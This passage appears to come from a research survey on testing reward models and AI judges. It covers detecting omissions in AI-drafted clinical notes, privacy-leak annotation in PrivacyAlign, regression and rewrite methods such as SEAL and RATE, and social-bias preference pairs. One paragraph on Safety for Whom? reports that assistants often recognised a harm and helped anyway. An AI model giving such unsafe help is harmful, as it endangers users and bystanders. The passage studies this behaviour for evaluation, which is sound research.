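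Fox and colleagues also recorded how much of the fact survived, because clinical notes repeat themselves. A finding may appear under the examination and again in the reasoning behind the diagnosis. The benchmark has three levels:

- complete removal, where nothing survives (150 pairs)
- fragment trace, where part of the removed statement or a neighbouring phrase survives (86 pairs)
- restatement trace, where a second full statement of the fact survives elsewhere in the note (57 pairs)

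These 293 omissions, together with 202 notes in which a fact was added or altered, make up the evaluation set. It covers 112 consultations.

### Why so many removals failed

Of the 1,791 facts that Fox and colleagues located in the clean notes, 32% appeared in more than one place, which made complete removal difficult. In the latest round of construction, they attempted 126 complete removals, and a panel of two models passed only 71. In 29 of the 55 failures, the note still mentioned the fact, and in 28 it no longer read naturally. A removal could fail in more than one way, and some also deleted other facts. Some of the failures are explained by badly chosen targets, such as "past surgical and medical history", which covers several facts and has no single place in a note. But Fox and colleagues argue that such targets do not account for the two most common kinds of failure.

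Without the verification, either of those failures would distort the test. If the fact is still in the response, the response hasn't become worse in the intended way, and an unchanged score looks like insensitivity. If the text reads badly, the score may fall because of the writing, and a scorer that doesn't penalize the missing fact can appear to pass.

Discarding the failures also has a drawback, because the remaining pairs favour facts that appear only once, in a sentence that is easy to remove. Of the critical points that a scribe could plausibly get wrong, 52% appeared in the note more than once. The 114 partial removals that passed, out of 151, bring some of these cases back into the benchmark.

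### Comparing a pair and flagging a single note

Fox and colleagues measured paired discrimination, which adds half of the ties to the share of pairs in which the damaged note $y_i'$ scores below its clean twin $y_i$:

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i,y_i') < r(x_i,y_i)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i,y_i') = r(x_i,y_i)\big]\Big)$$

where each indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Chance is again 50%.

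The measure requires a clean twin for each note, but a hospital using a judge has only the one note, which the judge either flags or passes. The hospital needs to know what share of notes with omissions the judge flags and what share of clean notes it flags by mistake. A judge could order every pair correctly and still be useless for flagging omissions if its scores vary more between consultations than between the two notes of a pair.

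The eight judge designs combine three two-way choices. The judge either checks only whether the transcript supports everything in the note, or also checks whether the note is complete. It answers yes or no, or gives a score from 0 to 10. It answers once, or eight times with the answers averaged. All eight designs used the same GPT model with reasoning switched off.

| What the judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired, added or altered facts | Paired, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
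|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes/no | 1 | 87.5% | 50.0% | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Yes/no | 8 | 90.4% | 50.9% | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 79.2% | 53.9% | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 86.9% | 59.1% | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support | Score | 1 | 91.1% | 54.9% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | Score | 8 | 94.4% | 58.2% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 89.5% | 58.5% | 4.7% | 5.7% |
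| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 93.9% | 63.4% | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Every design scored far higher on added or altered facts (79% to 94%) than on omissions (50% to 63%). Four of the designs check only support, and their instructions don't mention completeness, which arguably explains their low scores on omissions. That explanation does not apply to the other four. Naming completeness in the instructions raised paired discrimination on omissions by only 4 to 8 points.

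None of the eight is usable on single notes. The yes/no designs that check completeness flag about 41% of the notes with an omission, but they also flag 32% of the clean ones.

Most of the poor paired results come from ties. When the judge scored support and completeness once, it gave both notes the same score in 63% of the omission pairs. It scored the damaged note lower in 27% and higher in 10%. Asking the judge eight times reduced the ties to 41%, but it scored the damaged note higher in some of the pairs that were no longer tied, so paired discrimination rose by only 5 points.

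The best design, in the last row of the table, reached 69% on complete removals, 61% on fragment traces and 53% on restatement traces. It also reached 68% on critical facts and 57% on peripheral ones. Every deletion shortens the note, and the study has no control edit that deletes harmless text, but peripheral omissions come close to one. Because the judge scored higher on critical facts, it probably responded to the importance of the missing fact and not only to the shorter note, although there are only 39 peripheral omissions.

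Fox and colleagues made all the additions and alterations in an earlier round and most of the omissions in a later one, so differences in how they made the edits could explain some of the gap. The best design scored 63.4% on all omissions and 61.0% on the 185 new ones, which implies about two thirds on the 108 older ones. It scored 93.9% on the additions and alterations from the earlier round, so the construction alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The gap may be smaller for real errors, though, since the same design scored only 83% on MEDEC, a collection of clinical errors that physicians labelled.

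The choice of model mattered more for single notes. With a Gemini model as judge, two of the designs again did much better on added or altered facts (95% and 96%) than on omissions (55% and 68%). But the better of the two flagged about 20% of notes with an omission and less than 4% of clean notes. No design did this well with the GPT model. The Gemini model could not run without reasoning, so either the model or the reasoning could explain the improvement.

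Human reviewers may not be subject to the same weakness in catching omissions compared with other errors. Fox and colleagues did not test any, but they cite a study by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of that study, reports that they missed two thirds of the erroneous messages on average. Overall accuracy is not comparable between the two studies because the task was different and the physicians had no source document to check against.

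### Rewording, voting and prompt optimization

Most attempts to improve the judge changed how often it flagged something without making the flags more informative. For example, switching from a verdict to a score lowered both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Using eight answers instead of one raised paired discrimination by less than 4 points on average.

One wording change, an explicit instruction to report omissions, did help. The researchers tested it on a judge that their company already used in production, whose prompt said that omissions are not errors. With that prompt, the judge flagged 16% of the notes with an omission. It flagged 13% when the line was deleted, which left omissions unmentioned, and 26% with the explicit instruction. False alarms stayed at 12% in all three versions. Telling a judge to look for a quality can therefore matter more than removing an instruction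 to ignore it, but even the best version reached only 56% paired discrimination.

Fox and colleagues also used GEPA, an optimizer in which a second model reads descriptions of the judge's mistakes and rewrites the prompt. The winning prompt for the best whole-note design improved paired discrimination by 0.4 points on consultations not used in the search, which is smaller than the variation of about 6 points either way across repeated runs of the old prompt.

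The search was limited because it ran every candidate prompt without reasoning. An early winner instructed the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check each one, which is hard to do in a short answer. When Fox and colleagues ran the same prompt with reasoning on the held-out consultations, paired discrimination on omissions rose from 55% to 67%. Reasoning also raised the score of the plain prompt for support and completeness from 57% to 67%. Because reasoning also helped with added and altered facts, the gap between those errors and omissions remained.

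### Checking listed facts one by one

Two methods did achieve usable detection on the benchmark. Both use a series of questions about particular facts instead of a single question about whether anything is missing.

The first is a pipeline of several model calls. One call lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. Another drops weak or duplicated facts and grades the rest by severity. The model then checks whether the note contains each fact. If any critical fact is absent, the pipeline flags the note and identifies the missing fact. It flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the clean ones.

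The second is the prompt that GEPA found, run as a single call with reasoning. It scores the note from 0 to 10, and any score below 10 counts as a flag. In a majority vote over three runs, it flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the clean ones, at about a tenth of the pipeline's cost if each consultation produces one note. The flag does not identify the missing fact.

There is good evidence that the pipeline did better because it checked each fact separately. When Fox and colleagues gave its list of facts to an ordinary whole-note judge, paired discrimination on omissions rose from 57% to 63%, while a version of the pipeline that returned a verdict for each fact reached 79% on the same pairs. The evidence for the single call is weaker, because the plain prompt with reasoning matched the optimized prompt's paired discrimination of 67%. The optimized prompt differed in giving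 nearly all clean notes exactly 10, but nobody tested whether the plain prompt would do the same with reasoning.

Averaging the pipeline's verdicts into a single score can also obscure an omission that the scorer has already detected. By these verdicts, clean notes contain an average of 95.3% of the listed facts and notes with an omission 92.9%, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the average. On the held-out consultations, a threshold on this average caught 7.6% of the notes with an omission, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% from the same verdicts with the same rate of false alarms. Fox and colleagues did not test reward models, but a small drop in a reward model's score could have the same cause.

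Another weakness of the averaged score is that an invented fact does not lower it. Its paired discrimination was only 66% on added and altered facts, so a pipeline of this kind needs a second judge to check that the transcript supports the note.

The pipeline flagged none of the 57 restatement traces, and the single call flagged four. Whether these misses are failures is debatable, since the fact is still in the note. Fox and colleagues reply that in 55 of the 61 such pairs they built, the surviving statement was under a different heading, where a reader who consults only one part of the note would not find it.

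One reason for caution about the pipeline's success is that it lists facts from the transcript, much as the benchmark's construction did, so it may have an advantage that it would lose elsewhere. A simpler fact-checking recipe with different prompts achieved similar paired discrimination, which partly answers this concern. A physician reviewed ten disagreements between the pipeline and the best whole-note judge and sided with the pipeline in all of them, but he is an author of the study. Another reason for caution is that the authors designed the pipeline, sell evaluation tools, and settled on both flagging rules after seeing some of the results. They have released the prompts and the benchmark judgements for others to check.

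The rates did not hold on real notes. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from the commercial scribes, 87 of which had a verified omission. The pipeline flagged 52% of those 87 notes and 22% of the notes in which the earlier audit had found no error. The single call flagged 85% and 44% of the same two groups. Real notes leave out many small things, so a rule tuned on nearly complete notes flags too many of them, although some of the apparent false alarms may be omissions that the audit missed. With a new threshold, the single call caught 32% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The best whole-note judge, with its threshold unchanged, caught 30% at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

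All the consultations were in English and came from British and American primary and outpatient care. Fox and colleagues cite DeLucia and colleagues (2026), whose judges of completeness in medical chatbot answers also did little better than chance. In other fields the expected content may be harder to list. A transcript determines what a clinical note could contain, but a request for advice or an email has no such source, so the tester must first decide which missing facts a reader would have wanted.

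## Human-labelled comparisons on privacy and harm to third parties

Tests of privacy and harm to third parties depend on human judgment because a tester can't look up whether a sentence reveals too much about someone, as they could look up a correct date. Human labellers often disagree about whether a change should raise or lower the score.

### Who receives the information

Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity (2004) explains privacy in terms of norms about how information should pass between people, which depend on their roles and relationships. For example, an employee can properly tell her manager her diagnosis, and the manager can perhaps share it with an occupational-health nurse, but emailing it to clients would violate her privacy.

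The simplest tests use an edit that makes a response worse in every context, such as adding 1 to the final number of a sum. Privacy can't be tested this way because no edit violates it in every context. Whether an edit makes the response worse also depends on the prompt, and a scorer has to infer the relevant norm from clues about who is writing to whom.

### Harm to people outside the conversation

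A response can harm a third party who neither wrote the prompt nor is asked to rate the answer. A rater who imagines being the user can easily miss this harm, since the user may be satisfied with an email that discloses someone else's illness.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, recorded who was harmed in 499 generative-AI incidents from two public databases. Most incidents harmed people or groups who had not been using the system. Velázquez and colleagues had earlier analysed 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds and found that the great majority harmed the person using the system.

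The finding is only partly relevant to reward models. Li and colleagues found that malicious use, often with deepfakes, was the most common cause, with 198 cases. Harm to third parties came mostly from how people used the systems, while harm to users came mostly from faults in the systems, such as false statements. When a fraudster requests a fake voice recording and receives it, the system has done what he asked, so the case is closer to a test of refusal than to a test of unstated qualities.

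But the databases probably under-count less visible failures. They record individual public events, and Li et al. warn that sensational cases such as deepfakes may be over-reported. If an assistant mentions a colleague's illness to clients, the incident is unlikely to make the news, and the colleague may never find out.

### PrivacyAlign and its annotators

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) collected human judgments on ordinary privacy leaks. In its scenarios, an AI agent reads a user's emails, calendar or stored memories and then writes a message or post on the user's behalf. Three large open-weight models generated the scenarios and candidate messages. A pair entered the dataset only if all three models rated both messages sensible and judged that at least one leaked private information, and a majority judged one message better than the other.

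The annotators read the story, the user's instruction and the two messages. They marked whether each message leaked sensitive information and whether it omitted something relevant, then chose the better message and explained why. The dataset has 1,350 pairs with 3,516 annotations from 599 people.

Two annotators gave the same leak label 78.4% of the time and agreed at a similar rate on the other two questions. The formula for Cohen's kappa is

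$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected if people answered at random but kept their overall rate of "yes".

| Question | Agreement between two annotators | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Which message is better? | 78.1% | 0.606 |
| Does this message leak? | 78.4% | 0.558 |
| Does this message omit something relevant? | 75.8% | 0.120 |

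The kappas for leaks and omissions differ so much, despite nearly equal raw agreement, because chance agreement is higher for omissions. In the training part of the dataset, 57.6% of the leak labels were "yes", so two people answering "yes" at random at that rate would agree about 51% of the time. Only 16.5% of messages were marked for omissions, which raises chance agreement to about 72%.

An agreement rate of 78% between annotators affects the measured accuracy in any test that uses these labels. If every message had a true label and annotators erred independently at the same rate, each would be right about 88% of the time. In a test that relied on one annotator's view of which version is worse, a perfect scorer would then appear to succeed on 88% of pairs, and a scorer that is right 80% of the time would appear to succeed on 73%.

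On the same assumption, a majority of three annotators would be right about 96% of the time. But when Tamber and colleagues labelled 60 messages themselves with special care, the annotators' majority matched those labels with a kappa of only 0.62, or roughly 81% agreement if leaks were about as common as in the training data. The sample is small, but the gap suggests that some of the disagreement is systematic. The annotators may have had different standards of privacy, or may have understood the scenario differently, since they did not see the agent's tool results or stored memories. In such cases, a scorer that disagrees with the majority is not necessarily wrong.

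Keeping only the pairs on which all annotators agree would make the labels more reliable but leave mostly obvious leaks. PrivacyAlign already leans toward obvious leaks because three models all had to agree on a leak before any person saw the pair. After giving a first answer, annotators also saw an AI-written comparison of the two messages and could use it to revise their answer, which may also have raised agreement.

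### How well reward models predict the human verdict

Tamber and colleagues used the annotations to train three small models as generative reward models, which write a short line of reasoning before their verdict. Each model read the task and both messages, classified each message as leaking or not, and scored its preference from −2 to +2. The table shows their accuracy on the 200 test pairs.

| Model | Human preference, untrained | Human preference, trained | Leak label, untrained | Leak label, trained |
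|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.7% | 77.0% | 44.0% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.0% | 77.0% | 46.1% | 79.2% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 52.2% | 83.0% | 48.5% | 82.1% |

The untrained models' scores are worse than they look, because a model that always answered "leak" would be right about 58% of the time if leaks are as common in the test pairs as in the training pairs. Under the same assumption, a model that never answered "leak" would be right about 42% of the time. Qwen3-4B's 44% is therefore what one would expect from a model that seldom noticed a leak, although malformed answers could also have lowered it. The models had to give an explicit leak label, so failing to mention privacy does not explain their poor results.

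Training on 1,150 pairs raised every figure by about 30 points or more. The trained models came close to the rate at which two annotators agree, although matching the consensus of three or more people is easier than matching one. So small models can learn a good deal about this kind of leak from a modest number of comparisons. But the same three models wrote the training and test messages. Leaks were also a stated criterion throughout, so the experiment does not show how a reward model trained on general preferences would treat a leak it had not been asked to look for.

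### Giving a judge the human annotations

Annotations can also go straight into a judge's prompt. The judge sees two reference messages for the same scenario, along with all the annotators' marks and comments on them, and then grades a new message. The judge is instructed to treat the annotations as guidance and to use its own judgment where they seem mistaken.

Tamber and colleagues first measured whether four judges (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5) agreed with one another on new messages. With the annotations, average kappa rose from 0.47 to 0.71 for leaks and from 0.25 to 0.44 for omissions, and it rose for every pair of judges. Higher agreement does not by itself show that the judgments improved, because judges who read the same annotations will tend to agree even where the annotations are wrong.

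Comparing the judges' labels with the researchers' own labels for the 60 messages is a better check. For leaks, the judges' average kappa with those labels was 0.45 without annotations and 0.54 when they saw the annotations for the other message in the pair, which is the condition closest to practical use. This improvement is much smaller than the rise in agreement between judges. GPT-5.5 went from 0.59 to 0.67, slightly above the 0.62 of the annotators' majority, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0.33 to 0.46.

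The method only works for scenarios that people have already annotated, so it can make a fixed test set more reliable but cannot help a judge assess an email that no annotator has seen.

### What SEAL measures

Some researchers look for the weight that a reward model gives to privacy without making any edits. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, used a public dataset of 160,800 pairs of dialogues from Anthropic, in which people had chosen the more helpful or harmless one. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every dialogue for 19 yes/no features, including harmlessness, eloquence and breaking privacy. The researchers then fitted a regression to the scores of a small OpenAssistant reward model trained on this dataset, among others:

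$$r(t_i) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t_i(\tau) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $t_i(\tau)$ is 1 if dialogue $t_i$ has feature $\tau$ and 0 if not, and $\alpha_i$ accounts for what the two dialogues in a pair share, such as the prompt. Revel and colleagues call the coefficient $\beta_\tau$ the feature imprint. For harmlessness it was 2.09, on scores that ran from −8.5 to 6.2. For an earlier version of the reward model, trained without this dataset, it was −0.85. Preserving privacy was among the five features that influenced the score most, along with harmlessness, helpfulness, eloquence and positive sentiment.

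It is tempting to conclude that the reward model would lower its score if someone added a leak to a response. The regression holds constant only the features on its list, however, while an edit can hold constant the whole of the response apart from the leak. Suppose that the score really depends on privacy $P$ and on some quality $Q$ that is missing from the list, such as whether the response suggests another way to get help:

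$$r = \alpha + \beta P + \gamma Q + \varepsilon$$

A regression on $P$ alone then estimates

$$\hat\beta \approx \beta + \gamma\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the average difference in $Q$ between responses that protect privacy and responses to the same prompt that do not. Say that the reward model ignores privacy ($\beta = 0$) and adds 1.5 points for a helpful alternative, and that protective responses offer one 60 percentage points more often. The regression reports an imprint of 0.9 for privacy, but deleting the leak and changing nothing else would leave the score where it was. The bias can also run the other way. If leaking responses are more detailed and the model rewards detail, the imprint may be near zero even though the model penalises leaks.

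Overlap between features makes the privacy coefficient even harder to interpret. Most people would not call a response harmless if it exposes somebody's address. Because the regression also includes harmlessness, the privacy coefficient describes the effect of violating privacy while the harmlessness label stays the same, which is an unusual case. Revel and colleagues dropped features that the others predicted too well, but this does not remove milder overlap. Regression is still useful for finding attributes that deserve a proper test, and it takes little enough computation to run on a whole dataset.

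The study also found that the reward model scored the rejected dialogue higher in 26% of the pairs, even though it was trained on them. Both versions of the reward model disagreed with the human choice in 18% of all pairs, and GPT-4 Turbo's labels supported the human choice in only 34% of those. Some of the human labels may be poor, or the models may judge helpfulness and harm by similar standards that differ from the raters'.

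### Social datasets turned into preference pairs

*Misaligned by Reward* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) converted five existing datasets into comparisons that a reward model can score. The dataset closest to privacy is a set of 1,183 synthetic prompts from the company Gretel, each with a safe and an unsafe response. Its information hazards category has 274 pairs and includes leaks of personal data and breaches of privacy. Moral Stories supplies 2,000 pairs in which a person either follows or breaks a social norm. ETHICS covers several kinds of moral judgment, and StereoSet and WinoGender test social bias.

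For Moral Stories, Ghazaryan and Dönmez deliberately left the norm out of the prompt, so the model is tested on a quality the prompt doesn't state. In one story, Jerry is late for work and can't find his toothbrush, but his partner's is in the bathroom. The model has to score the version where he buys a new toothbrush above the one where he borrows his partner's.

The first version of the study, from May 2026, tested five reward models and two general chat models and concluded that they "fall well short of strong social intelligence". Most of the models were small or old. A later revision covers 27 models and analyses five of them, all reward models, in detail. Its results are quite different.

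| Pairs | Best of seven models, first version | Range of five reward models, revision |
|---|---|---|
| Gretel, all categories | 70.5% | 84.0–92.2% |
| Gretel, information hazards | 77% | 90.5–96.4% |
| Moral Stories | 69.6% | 88.0–95.1% |
| ETHICS | 66.5% | 70.3–75.1% |

Better reward models thus choose the private or considerate response in about nine cases out of ten, but the responses also differ in other ways that make the right one much easier to pick. In Gretel's dataset, an unsafe response may comply with a suspicious request while the safe one declines and suggests a legitimate alternative, so a reward model could score well by favouring polite refusals in general. Moral Stories attaches a consequence to each action. In one story, Jerry buys a toothbrush and a coworker compliments him on his teeth, but when he borrows his partner's instead, she ends the relationship and throws him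 out. A reward model that favoured happy endings would get this pair right even if it had not learned the norm.

A reward model can do well on a bias test for one attribute and badly on a test for a similar one. In StereoSet, the reward model chooses between a stereotypical sentence and one that contradicts the stereotype. Skywork-8B, a strong reward model, chose against the stereotype in 57% of the pairs about race but in only 36% of the pairs about gender. The eight models with the highest scores on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, all leaned towards gender stereotypes. Seven of them leaned against stereotypes of both race and religion, so those seven would have passed a suite that covered only those two attributes.

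WinoGender comes closest to a controlled edit. Its sentences differ in a single pronoun, as in "The technician told the customer that he could pay with cash" and the same sentence with "she" or "they". But "they" sometimes changes the verb too, which explains part of ArmoRM-8B's apparent gender preference. In the 34 of 240 pairs where "was" became "were", the model preferred the neutral version to the female one 71% of the time, against 50% in the rest.

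The results also depend on how the prompt introduces the sentence. Skywork-8B preferred the female version to the male one in 27% of pairs when given the sentence alone, and in 39% when the prompt included an instruction to complete the sentence. Rescoring identical inputs with a different batch size, which should not change the scores, reversed 2% to 20% of WinoGender decisions, depending on the model.

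Results on a set of everyday moral judgments from ETHICS changed far more. About half of the original pairs mistakenly joined unrelated stories. On correctly matched pairs, INF-ORM-70B chose the acceptable action only 39% of the time with the original prompt, worse than guessing, and 99.6% of the time with an instruction that suited the task. A tester who used only the original prompt might have reported that the model preferred unacceptable actions.

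### Recognising who would be harmed

If a score doesn't change after an edit that endangers a bystander, the scorer may have missed the harm or given it no weight, as with factual errors. *Safety for Whom?* (Han, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to distinguish the two, although it tested assistants, not reward models. Its benchmark has 2,902 harmful requests to an assistant that sees through the user's camera, such as one on smart glasses. The possible victim is the user, another person in view, someone outside the scene, or nobody in particular.

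The benchmark scores recognition separately from refusal. The assistant answers one question about what the user intends to do and another about whether the action could cause harm and, if so, who would be affected, how, and with what consequence. GPT-4.1 compares the replies with a reference that also lists plausible alternatives, and awards up to 5 points for the three parts of the harm. An assistant counts as having understood the request if it identifies the intended action and scores at least 3 points.

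Han and colleagues chose the pass mark by comparing GPT-4.1 with three human reviewers on 225 responses. At a pass mark of 3, GPT-4.1 agreed with the reviewers with a balanced accuracy of 89%, which weights understood and misunderstood cases equally. Because the pass mark is below full marks, the combined score is only a rough measure of whether an assistant noticed the bystander in particular. The score for the affected party alone would be more informative.

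Han and colleagues report that assistants often recognised a harm and helped anyway, and that bystanders were not always the worst protected. Gemma 4 E4B gave an unsafe response to 63% of the requests that endangered the user and 51% of those that endangered another person in view. An assistant can often detect the harm in these requests because the user asks for something harmful outright, but a harm that only the response introduces is harder to detect.

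The same questions would work on a language-model judge. A tester could ask the judge who the edited response might hurt, then check whether its score fell in the cases where it identified the right person. The question would go in a separate call so that it does not influence the score. Most reward models output only a number, so this test cannot be used on them.

### An edited pair that would isolate the leak

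None of the privacy comparisons above isolates the effect of the leak. The two messages in a PrivacyAlign pair, for example, can differ in length, tone, structure and completeness as well as in what they disclose. The comparisons show which message people prefer and how often a scorer agrees, but not how much the leak affected either choice.

In the earlier example of the email to clients, the version that revealed the colleague's diagnosis scored 2.3. The tester can replace the sentence about the diagnosis with a harmless one that is equally long and personal, such as a remark that the colleague has been with the firm for nine years. If this version scores 2.5, revealing the diagnosis lowers the score by 0.2 relative to a harmless detail.

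Some doubt remains because the sentences differ in more than privacy. An illness might sound more serious or sympathetic than a work anniversary. One remedy, based on contextual integrity, is to keep both emails and change the context. In a second prompt, the colleague's note adds that she is happy for clients to know why she is away. The scores are again invented.

| Prompt | Email with harmless detail | Email with diagnosis | Difference |
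|---|---|---|---|
| No permission to share | 2.5 | 2.3 | −0.2 |
| Permission to share | 1.9 | 2.0 | +0.1 |

The constant for each prompt cancels within its row, so the two differences are comparable. Subtracting one row from the other gives

$$\big[r(x_1,y_{\text{leak}}) - r(x_1,y_{\text{plain}})\big] - \big[r(x_2,y_{\text{leak}}) - r(x_2,y_{\text{plain}})\big] = -0.2 - 0.1 = -0.3$$

where $x_1$ is the prompt without permission and $x_2$ the prompt with it. Any bonus for the tone or subject of the diagnosis sentence also cancels if it is the same in both rows. What remains is the effect of the missing permission, which is close to what "leak" means. People would still have to confirm that the permission makes the disclosure acceptable, and that it doesn't also make the diagnosis seem more relevant to the clients.

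Harm to a bystander is easier to isolate because changing the location can be enough to remove it. For example, advice to stack parcels against the neighbour's fire exit becomes harmless if "garden wall" replaces "fire exit". The rest of the sentence stays the same, and its length barely changes.

Deleting a leak from an existing response is riskier, because sensitive and useful information are often in the same sentence. "She is having chemotherapy until 14 May" discloses an illness, but clients can also learn from it when to expect her back. If a tester removes the whole sentence, the email becomes more private but less useful, and a lower score could be correct because the date is missing.

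PrivacyAlign shows that this conflict is common. When Tamber and colleagues instructed Claude Opus 4.7 to take more care with privacy, the share of its messages with a leak fell from 34% to 23%, but the share with an omission rose from 11% to 17%. Qwen3-8B's leak rate fell from 75% to 47% and its omission rate rose from 41% to 59% after training with one of the generative reward models, which had learned from preferences and leak labels but not omission labels.

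Annotators in PrivacyAlign largely judged whether a message left something out by comparing it with the other message, so a rater who sees the original beside the cut version may notice the missing date and prefer the email that leaks private information. Replacing the private detail with a vaguer one usually works better than deleting it. "She is away until 14 May" keeps the date and drops the illness, and "She is on medical leave until 14 May" drops only the diagnosis. Only some people would accept the second sentence in an email to clients, so the tester should collect several votes on each edited pair and report how they split alongside the change in score.

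## Rewriting one attribute while holding the rest fixed

A tester can edit a few responses carefully by hand, but a test with thousands of pairs usually relies on a language model to rewrite them. Even when told to change only one attribute, the model often changes others. GPT-4o, for example, tends to correct spelling mistakes whatever change the tester requests. Reber and colleagues designed RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) to keep these off-target changes from distorting the result.

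### The effect that a perfect edit would measure

Let $W$ be 1 for a response that has the attribute and 0 for one that lacks it. For a prompt $X$, let $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ be two versions of the response that are identical apart from $W$. The average treatment effect is the expected difference between their scores:

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0))\big]$$

A positive value means that the scorer rewards the attribute. The mean score change defined earlier subtracts in the opposite order, so a sensitive scorer gets a negative value there. The effect can't be observed directly in a dataset, because a dataset normally contains only one of the two versions of each response.

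The effect may depend on which responses the tester starts from, so statisticians also define it for each group separately:

$$\text{ATT} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0)) \mid W=1\big]$$

$$\text{ATU} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0)) \mid W=0\big]$$

ATT and ATU stand for the average treatment effect on the treated and on the untreated. If the attribute is discretion, the ATT is the average loss in score from making discreet emails indiscreet, and the ATU is the average gain from making indiscreet emails discreet. The ATE is the average of the two, weighted by group size. Reber and colleagues found that the ATT and ATU can differ substantially, and they see no reason to expect the two to match, since human preferences are often asymmetric too.

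Most perturbation tests damage good responses and therefore estimate the ATT. But a developer whose model already leaks private details may want to know whether removing those details from its messages would raise the score, which requires estimating the ATU.

### Why a comparison of labelled groups misleads

The cheapest alternative to editing is to label existing responses and subtract the average score of those without the attribute from the average score of those with it. This difference has two parts:

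$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid W=1] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid W=0] = \text{ATT} + \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(0)) \mid W=1\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(0)) \mid W=0\big]\Big)$$

The part in large brackets is the gap that would remain between the groups if every response lacked the attribute. Suppose that discreet emails average 2.4 and indiscreet ones 1.8, and that the discreet emails would average 2.3 if someone inserted a private detail into each. Discretion accounts for 0.1 of the 0.6 gap, and the remaining 0.5 comes from other differences between the groups, like the typos in the earlier example about sentiment. More data would make the estimate of the 0.6 gap more precise but would not bring it closer to 0.1.

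Reber and colleagues demonstrated the problem using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness, complexity and other qualities. They drew samples of about 5,150 responses with increasingly strong correlations between helpfulness and complexity, and scored them all with the same reward model, ArmoRM. As the correlation rose, the estimated effect of helpfulness grew in the group comparison but stayed nearly constant in the rewritten pairs.

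Researchers still use group comparisons. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) assesses sensitivity to length by plotting the average score of preferred answers to mathematics problems against answer length. Several reward models gave longer answers much lower scores. But longer answers may belong to harder problems, and the scores include a constant that differs from problem to problem, so the plot cannot show how lengthening a given answer would change its score.

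### Rewriting the rewrite

RATE replaces the missing version of each response with a rewrite and then corrects for the rewriter's habits:

1. The tester labels each response as having the attribute or lacking it.
2. A language model rewrites the response to have the opposite value, with an instruction to change nothing else.
3. The same model rewrites the result back to the original value.
4. The reward model scores the two rewrites, and the tester subtracts the score of the one without the attribute from the score of the one with it.
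5. The tester averages these differences, separately for each group if the ATT and ATU are of interest.

If $\text{Re}(y,w)$ is the rewrite of response $y$ to attribute value $w$, the difference for a response that starts with the attribute is

$$\delta = R\big(x,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(x,\text{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

This formula compares two texts that the same model wrote starting from the original response, and excludes the original itself. Any correction that the model makes in both texts therefore cancels out. The result describes the average effect of one chosen attribute, whereas a counterfactual explanation is a small change that reverses the scorer's preference in a single case.

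Reber and colleagues illustrate this with an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel and had GPT-4o rewrite them. One of these reviews began with a misspelled version of "It was great to see some of my favorite stars".

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Many | −7.6 |
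| Rewrite | No | None | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | None | −5.6 |

The reward changes by 2.0 between the original and the first rewrite, which suggests that the reward model penalizes initial vowels. The two rewrites receive the same reward because neither has typos.

The second rewrite also shows how much the rewriter changes besides the attribute. It has the same attribute value as the original, so the two would get the same score if the edits were perfect. When Reber and colleagues rewrote dialogues from Anthropic's public preference data to change their sentiment, the scores of the second rewrites had a visibly different distribution from those of the originals.

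Such side effects are easy to underestimate. *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026), a study of AI agents rather than reward models, tested how agents perform when they continue from a shortened record of their earlier reasoning. As a control, the researchers paraphrased the record at roughly its original length. Success fell from 68 of 69 tasks to 59, so the paraphrases had changed more than the wording, and the control could not isolate the effect of length.

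### Experiments with a known answer

Checking an estimate of a treatment effect requires knowing the true effect, which should be close to zero in the vowel experiment. Reber and colleagues took the reviews that started with a vowel, gradually increased the share of misspelled words in them, and scored all the reviews with the reward model FsfairX. The estimated effect of starting with a vowel became increasingly negative under both the group comparison and the single rewrite, but stayed near zero under the double rewrite.

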